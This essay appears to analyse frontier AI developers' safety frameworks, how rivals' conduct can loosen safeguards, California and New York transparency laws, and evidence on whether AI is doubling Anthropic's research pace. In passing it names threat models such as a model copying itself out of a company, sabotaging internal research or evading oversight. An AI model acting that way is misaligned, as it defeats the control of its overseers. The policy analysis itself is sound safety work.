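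There are some checks on this. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report. An external review is also required if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Reviewers assess the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, so they could object if they thought Anthropic had relied on rivals' conduct in a report without disclosing it.

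### Anthropic's reasons

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argues that pausing is a collective action problem, because a company that paused alone would let careless developers set the pace and could lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic wrote this in February and left it in place in July, when it made small corrections to the same passage. The statement is weaker evidence about rivals than it may seem. Anthropic describes a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. That situation could fail to arise simply because no developer had paused, however careless the others were. The statement does show that Anthropic gave up its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before it could point to a case in which a pause had gone wrong.

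In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned away from regulation and toward competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the protections for the most capable models. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the best-equipped state attackers, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

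Karnofsky, speaking personally, put less weight on rivals than on the old policy's effects inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without a pause that might last years. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company great damage, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result, but wanted to remove the pressure. A company has less reason to convince itself that a high risk is low if it can acknowledge the risk without having to shut down its research.

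This is a good argument for separating the measurement of risk from its consequences, and it would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. It is not an argument for removing the consequences. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by having an outside body measure the risk while keeping the promise to pause.

Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic did not keep the old policy and invoke its footnote when the time came. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one realistic and one that the company expected to abandon. He also doubted that invoking the footnote would cause the public alarm that some people hoped for. The evidence of danger would still be ambiguous, so other developers would learn only that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient without anyone minding.

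Karnofsky thought a unilateral pause would work no better as a warning. He expected that it would make Anthropic look alarmist and that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He thought a pause could be right in some future circumstances, and had written a private document about them, but he had little confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

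### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more favorable as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in exchange.

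The temptation they describe remains under Version 3.4, because a low estimate of marginal risk would still help get a Risk Report past the board and the Trust. The temptation is probably weaker than before, since Anthropic may now proceed without showing that it has met a fixed standard.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report in which it admits high risk but defends deployment will not have the same effect. Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting this. He may well be right about most companies, but his claim is harder to accept about Anthropic, which had told the public that it would pause.

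They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Karnofsky hopes others will adopt similar policies, and expects outsiders to pressure them by comparing companies' reports. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Anthropic did a little to address the complaint about self-assessment in April, when it gave the Trust the power to demand external reviews and approve the reviewers. It still requires board approval for the most capable models only when marginal risk plays a major role.

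The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed it, but broke promises people had relied on. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Habryka nevertheless called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held it accountable for having made the promise.

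Anthropic can reply in part that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that since 2024 readers who noticed the footnote could see that the safeguards depended on other developers. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, as saying that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by now, and that the new commitments still have some weight because they bring in outside reviewers. None of this really answers the complaint about Hubinger's comment, since an employee who rebukes a doubter for not reading the policy is inviting people to rely on it.

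Mowshowitz also claims that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless other companies have explicitly committed to do otherwise, even if the added risk is large. Appendix A contradicts this for cases where Anthropic has a clear lead in automated research, because it would then have to delay regardless of what the others had promised. The claim is closer to the truth in a tight race, where Anthropic could cross the threshold a few weeks ahead of a careless rival without having to delay. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic would at least have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate if it lowered its safeguards.

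Mowshowitz mainly fears that Anthropic will use its rivals' behavior as a "basically universal excuse" to go ahead whenever stopping would hurt its interests. The empty cell in the grid allows this. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period despite significant harm to itself.

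## Google DeepMind, other developers and legal limits on loosening a framework

Google DeepMind considers other developers' conduct in its ordinary judgments about whether a model is safe enough. Its framework has no loosening clause, but it can still accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without making an exception to its rules. The current text is Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17. It is first on Google DeepMind's list of versions, and no newer edition had appeared by late September, according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+*, in the trade publication PPC Land.

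### Recommendations for the whole industry

Google still presents its security measures as recommendations that work only if other developers adopt them too. For each of its main capability thresholds, it recommends a security level for any developer's model weights, based on RAND's scale. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This is RAND's Level 2 with extra measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For AI that speeds up or automates AI research, it recommends Level 3 or Level 4.

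Google believes these recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and "of limited social utility if not". It also writes in the overview that its own adoption of certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google kept that sentence in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

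The argument is strongest when a thief could choose between similar models. If Sorrel, the invented company with the unfiltered chatbot, keeps its weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief who cannot break into Google can steal Sorrel's model instead, and Google's extra security achieves little. The argument is weaker if Google's model is much more capable, because Sorrel's model would then be less useful to the thief. The argument also leaves out the danger of a model copying itself out of the company, which Google also wants its security to prevent. Poor security at Sorrel would not make an escape by Google's model any less dangerous.

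### How rivals affect Google's decisions

Google applies the overview's general idea in its rules for accepting risk. Once a model has crossed a misuse threshold, Google may release it only after judging that the remaining risk is acceptable. Among other factors, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that releasing its own model is "less likely to materially increase risk" if another company's public model has crossed the same threshold and has less effective safeguards.

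Google treats security in a similar way. A model's weights should have the recommended level of protection, but Google may decide that less is adequate, for example if its security matches or exceeds what other developers give similar models. It may also adjust the recommendation if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

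For the thresholds on AI research, Google keeps the security comparison but leaves rivals' models out of the factors it lists for judging deployment safeguards. This makes sense, because a model that sabotages Google's own research is dangerous inside Google whatever other companies sell. But the list only gives examples, so Google has not ruled out considering rivals' models. Google also stresses that the whole field must adopt the Level 4 security it recommends for fully automated research.

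Rivals' models do not affect whether a model crosses one of Google's misuse thresholds, because Google measures the added danger against a world without generative AI. A model that could help a novice build a weapon would cross the threshold even if other chatbots on the market could do the same. Google would still have to assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, but it could cite the availability of those chatbots in that argument.

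### Why Google would have nothing to announce

Suppose Google has a model that has crossed its biological threshold, and Sorrel is already selling a chatbot that has crossed it too. Google wants to release its model with lighter identity checks than it had planned. A clause like OpenAI's would require Google to announce the change. Under Google's own framework, staff could instead list Sorrel's chatbot in their assessment and conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable with the lighter checks. If the responsible internal body agreed, Google could release the model and fully comply with its framework.

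Google does not promise to tell anyone that a rival's conduct affected such a decision. It aims to inform governments if a model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but in this case it would already have concluded that the risk was acceptable. It publishes safety reports and model cards, and could explain its reasoning there.

Silence from Google therefore tells outsiders less than silence from OpenAI, since Google has no duty to announce that it could breach.

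Google's security comparison could also keep security low across the whole industry. Suppose Google, Sorrel and Larch, another invented company, all have models that can automate AI research. Google recommends Level 4 security for such models, but all three companies are at Level 2. Under Google's test, each could call its security adequate because it matched the other two. OpenAI promises to exceed the protections of the rival it cites, whereas Google only needs to match the protections of similar models, and it does not specify which models.

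Google could probably find a competitor with weak safety practices easily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. However, these grades cover much more than safeguards, and a failing grade does not show that a company has a model as dangerous as the one Google wants to release.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

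Other companies' models can also matter at an earlier stage, when a developer tests whether its own model is dangerous. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. The result depends on which tools the control group is allowed to use. Suppose novices complete 10 percent of the steps in a laboratory exercise with a search engine, 40 percent with Sorrel's chatbot and 45 percent with a new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points compared with the search engine but only 5 compared with the chatbot. If the developer has set its threshold at 20 points, the model needs special safeguards under the first comparison but not under the second.

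Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, has no loosening clause, but it defines an uplift study as one in which the control group may use existing AI models. Elsewhere it uses a stricter baseline. Meta selects the catastrophes it plans for partly because nobody could currently cause them without general-purpose AI, and it compares cyberattacks with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies' models, and promises to publish the results.

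In April, Meta tightened one part of its framework and loosened another. It had previously assessed mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could easily answer no if a rival's model could do the same. It now assesses mainly whether the model would "substantially contribute", which can be true of both companies' models. But Meta also changed its response at the highest threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". At that level it promises tighter control of the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which could depend on what competitors spend on security.

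Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) makes the comparison with other developers' models more explicit. Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, partly by how much the model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Microsoft requires further safeguards only for high and critical models, so another company could reduce what Microsoft requires of itself by releasing a dangerous model. Microsoft's rules on assessment and safeguards have no loosening clause, and the company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

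Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model gives material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool and does not say whether a rival's chatbot would count, though read literally, the phrase includes one. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks. This threshold makes no comparison with other available tools, so a rival's model could not keep Amazon's below it.

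xAI (2026) does not mention rivals, marginal uplift or models already available in the framework that took effect on June 30. It promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This looks stricter than Google's text, but xAI has not said that it will ignore rivals when it decides what is acceptable.

| Developer | Trigger | Effect | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards in the same area, but must stay more protective than the rival | Must publicly acknowledge the change |
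| Anthropic, Appendix A | Anthropic has no clear lead, and a competitor is unsafe or the evidence is unclear | No duty to delay | Must publish a comparison if industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk helps justify going ahead |
| Google, releases | A public model at the same misuse threshold has weaker safeguards | May judge the remaining risk acceptable | None specific to rivals |
| Google, security | Similar models have the same security or less | May accept less than the recommended level | None specific to rivals |
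| Meta | Existing AI models are available to a control group | Measured uplift may be smaller | Publishes evaluation results and comparisons with similar models |
| Microsoft | Tools or open-weights models already offer similar help | Risk rating may be lower | Summarizes its evaluations; nothing specific to rivals |
| Amazon | Public research or tools already offer similar help | Model may not cross the weapons or cyber threshold | Publishes evaluation information at launch; nothing specific to rivals |
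| xAI | No such wording | None stated | None specific to rivals |

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, although some provisions start a year later, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four main duties for the developers the law covers: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before offering a new frontier model to others, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and reporting critical safety incidents to the same office. Large developers must also update their frameworks every year, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

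California's law leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes it as focused on transparency and risk management, with no new liability for the harm an AI system causes. A developer may therefore respond to a rival's weaker safeguards by weakening its own framework, without a regulator's permission. As signed, the law requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer must also comply with its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not.

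Larch shows how little this may constrain a developer in a hurry. Its framework requires it to hold back its new model for ten weeks while it finishes its security work. If it released the model in week three without changing the framework, it would break its own rules and risk a penalty. But it could amend the framework on the day of the release, cite Sorrel's unfiltered model, and publish its justification 30 days later. By then the model would have been on sale for over four weeks, with less than three weeks of security work left. The public would learn Larch's reasons too late to object before the release.

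New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the Californian approach closely. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Laws of this type constrain a developer most when its promises are precise. Larch has to amend its framework because it named a security standard that it no longer wants to meet. Google could reach the same result without amending its framework by deciding that its security was adequate compared with other developers', and xAI could do so by deciding that the risk was acceptable. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to write a vaguer framework, which may weaken safety promises even if no rival misbehaves.

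### OpenAI's separate legal document

OpenAI's loosening clause appears only in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI left it out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators and published in May 2026. That document is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which Google cites in a footnote.

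The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, applying to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for rivals' conduct. It also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail.

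If OpenAI used its loosening clause, it would still have to meet this second standard. Suppose it dropped identity checks on a model with biological capabilities because Sorrel had none. The clause might permit this under the Preparedness Framework, but under the legal document OpenAI would have to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable without the checks, regardless of what Sorrel did. In practice the second standard may add little, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable under both documents.

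The separation also affects what OpenAI has to publish. OpenAI promises to publish any material change to the legal document, with a justification, within 30 days. It presents such changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval. If OpenAI weakened only the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not changed its legal framework and owed no justification under Californian law. That argument would be harder to make if it changed the appendix on how it decides to deploy models, because the legal document refers readers to that appendix.

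Following the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a breach could cost a large company far more in the EU than in California. OpenAI promises to assess its legal framework at least once a year, and to draw up and carry out a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code. xAI also takes much of its terminology from the Code. Neither company's document accepts a rival's carelessness as a reason to weaken safeguards, which suggests that developers do not expect European regulators to accept that excuse.

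OpenAI's legal document covers models it has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they will evade oversight. This gap matters for automated AI research because if OpenAI used an unreleased model to speed up its research, most of its promises about that model would be in the Preparedness Framework, which contains the loosening clause.

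## The research automation threshold and who has reached it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, but at different levels. A company whose AI had doubled its rate of progress could be over Anthropic's threshold and still be far from the point at which OpenAI has promised to halt.

### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of full automation, OpenAI would accept either an agent that is better at research than human scientists or a generational improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.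 OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard for High models, and its promise to halt development applies to Critical ones.

The September 2025 version of Google's framework also has two levels. Google reaches the acceleration level once it has used AI to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

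Anthropic has one threshold, which it can reach in two ways. On the replacement route, its models could stand in for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. On the acceleration route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

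Anthropic tightened this definition in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if good ideas were running out, progress might fall to half its old speed without AI but hold steady with it. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because the two effects might continue to cancel each other out. It wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and it admits that this has been hard to define.

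| Threshold | What it takes | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of a strong engineer assisting every researcher | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research by AI that outperforms scientists, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI | Recommends Level 3 security |
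| Google, automation | AI can do the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Recommends Level 4 security |
| Anthropic, either route | AI can replace all researchers, or progress doubles because of automation | Security research, central logs, behavioral tests and externally reviewed reports; stronger measures only recommended |

Suppose Larch, the invented company, used to need 20 weeks to produce a new generation of models and now needs 10, because AI does most of the work. Larch has crossed Anthropic's threshold if it expects the acceleration to continue. It has probably crossed Google's acceleration level and almost certainly OpenAI's High level. But to reach OpenAI's Critical level on speed, it would have to get down to four weeks and stay there for months.

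Anthropic's threshold thus falls between OpenAI's two levels. It matters more than the safeguards in the table suggest, because the delay commitments in Appendix A also depend on it.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose a developer normally trains its models with three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup" per year (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so the developer would need an 81-fold scaleup in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

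AI researchers cannot easily make chip factories work faster, so most of the extra progress has to come from better methods. If computing power still grows threefold in the example, efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold total. Efficiency improves threefold in a normal year, so researchers would have to make three years' worth of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year to double overall progress.

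*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this as the first step in estimating how much AI must be helping the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. On assumptions Cotra considers reasonable, better methods would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

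The next step concerns experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power that AI assistance does not supply. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, in a simple formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experimental computing power)

With the same computing power, quadrupling research labor only doubles the pace of discovery, and increasing it ninefold triples the pace. Doubling overall progress would therefore take roughly four to nine times as much research labor.

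Cotra then adjusts the estimate upward because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Since progress has been faster for several months, Cotra thinks the necessary increase may now be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside the company.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labor accounted for 70 percent of the formula rather than half, tripling the pace of discovery would take about 4.8 times as much labor. At 30 percent, it would take about 39 times as much. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold gain from internal models that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

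People are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, so those reports deserve some suspicion. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that an earlier model had made them about four times as productive, but a writer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the true gain was that large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking.

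Under Cotra's formula, even a real fourfold gain would have left Anthropic short of its threshold. Discoveries would come twice as fast, so efficiency would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Combined with threefold growth in computing power, that would produce a 27-fold effective scaleup, equal to a year and a half of normal progress.

The amount of code staff produce is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold figure that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. A doubling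 of output would in any case be much too little to double the rate of progress.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic assesses the threshold in its Risk Reports. In its February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests.

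By August, acceleration short of full automation was the main issue. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less confident of this than before because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further improvement.

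According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was a factor of just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

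METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the example of ninefold yearly progress, that would be a 76-fold scaleup instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough for this difference to be meaningful. But Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than two" in the public version, so people who read only that version could not have known how close the figure was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

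METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15, the date the report covered, was low. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, but most of the researchers who looked into the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's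 models, mostly for analyzing data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

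This estimate had risen with newer models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7. Including the company's latest internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz says one could still argue from the public models alone that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

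METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the benchmarks in other ways. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

The public figures are therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern for a report about speeding up AI research. But the redactions mean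 that readers have to trust METR's judgment, as METR acknowledged.

There are some reasons to trust METR. It criticized the redactions openly, although it knew it might lose access to companies in the future as a result. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down a job offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most information about AI and its risks has come from the AI companies themselves.

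The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they show little about whether AI is getting better at choosing which research to do. METR's tests also lag behind the models' abilities. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

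### Whether AI is the cause

Under Anthropic's acceleration route, the rate of progress must double, and automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of that doubling. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but said this guess was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation, and thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

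Critics have another explanation for the whole jump in Anthropic's rate of improvement, which a pseudonymous author gave in response to METR in a thread of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems step by step. No one credits AI coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

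This is a serious objection, and Anthropic and METR accept part of it, since both think that something other than AI assistance helped start the acceleration. They disagree with nostalgebraist about why it has continued. On nostalgebraist's reading of the data, OpenAI's progress kept its faster pace after 2024, so a new training method can apparently speed up progress for a long time, even after researchers have made the easy improvements. METR may have a good answer, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

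METR's guess that AI explains 80 percent of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress suggests that the company may not have doubled its progress in the sense its policy requires. If the old rate was 1 and the current rate is 2, the rate without AI would now be 1.2. The current rate is then about 1.7 times the rate expected without AI, which is less than the doubling the policy requires. Cotra believes Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November, but she compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic's policy requires both comparisons. The 80 percent figure is too rough to show that Anthropic was below the threshold, but the calculation does show that a doubling on the benchmarks could fall short of it.

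The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious. It describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better models. Anthropic has gained about a twofold speedup from extra labor without running short of computing power for experiments, which Davidson takes to rule out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still appear a little later, which Davidson always thought was more plausible. The results therefore made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

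Anthropic is further from reaching the threshold by its replacement route. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at the company did describe "signs of life", early hints that it might soon do so.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic announced in the filings for its public share offering that it had crossed the threshold. In its first public prospectus, filed on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after the fact. In an amendment on November 2, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

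In the amendment, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

A week later, on November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

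On November 10, Anthropic filed a second amendment declaring the threshold met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Zinner observes that the two documents are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. But Appendix A applies to "highly capable" models, and in November the company declared the threshold crossed without naming a model that had crossed it.

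A good reason to let expectations count is that much of the evidence about acceleration, as Anthropic wrote in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". Suppose AI begins to double the pace of research at Larch in January. Larch might finish the first models to benefit in the summer, and it would need several of them to tell a new trend from one good result. If it waited for proof on the benchmarks, it might not act until the following year, after making two years' worth of progress.

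Outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of the redactions. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. It said it was still assessing the data and the implications.

Anthropic's claim is hard to assess because it appears in a prospectus. A company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose the finding even if it was unsure. It also had a reason to exaggerate, since, as 杨 points out, a claim that AI is speeding up its research advertises the company's technical strength as well as its risks. Exaggeration is less likely because METR, an outside group, had concluded five days earlier that the pace had roughly doubled. It seems reasonable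 to accept that Anthropic expects a doubling, but to remain unsure whether it had one in November.

### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's finding does not show that its rivals have crossed their own thresholds. Astra's Critical rating was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5 below even the High level for self-improvement. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's thresholds for machine-learning research. Both companies have released much stronger models since then, so these results are poor evidence of whether their current models have reached the thresholds.

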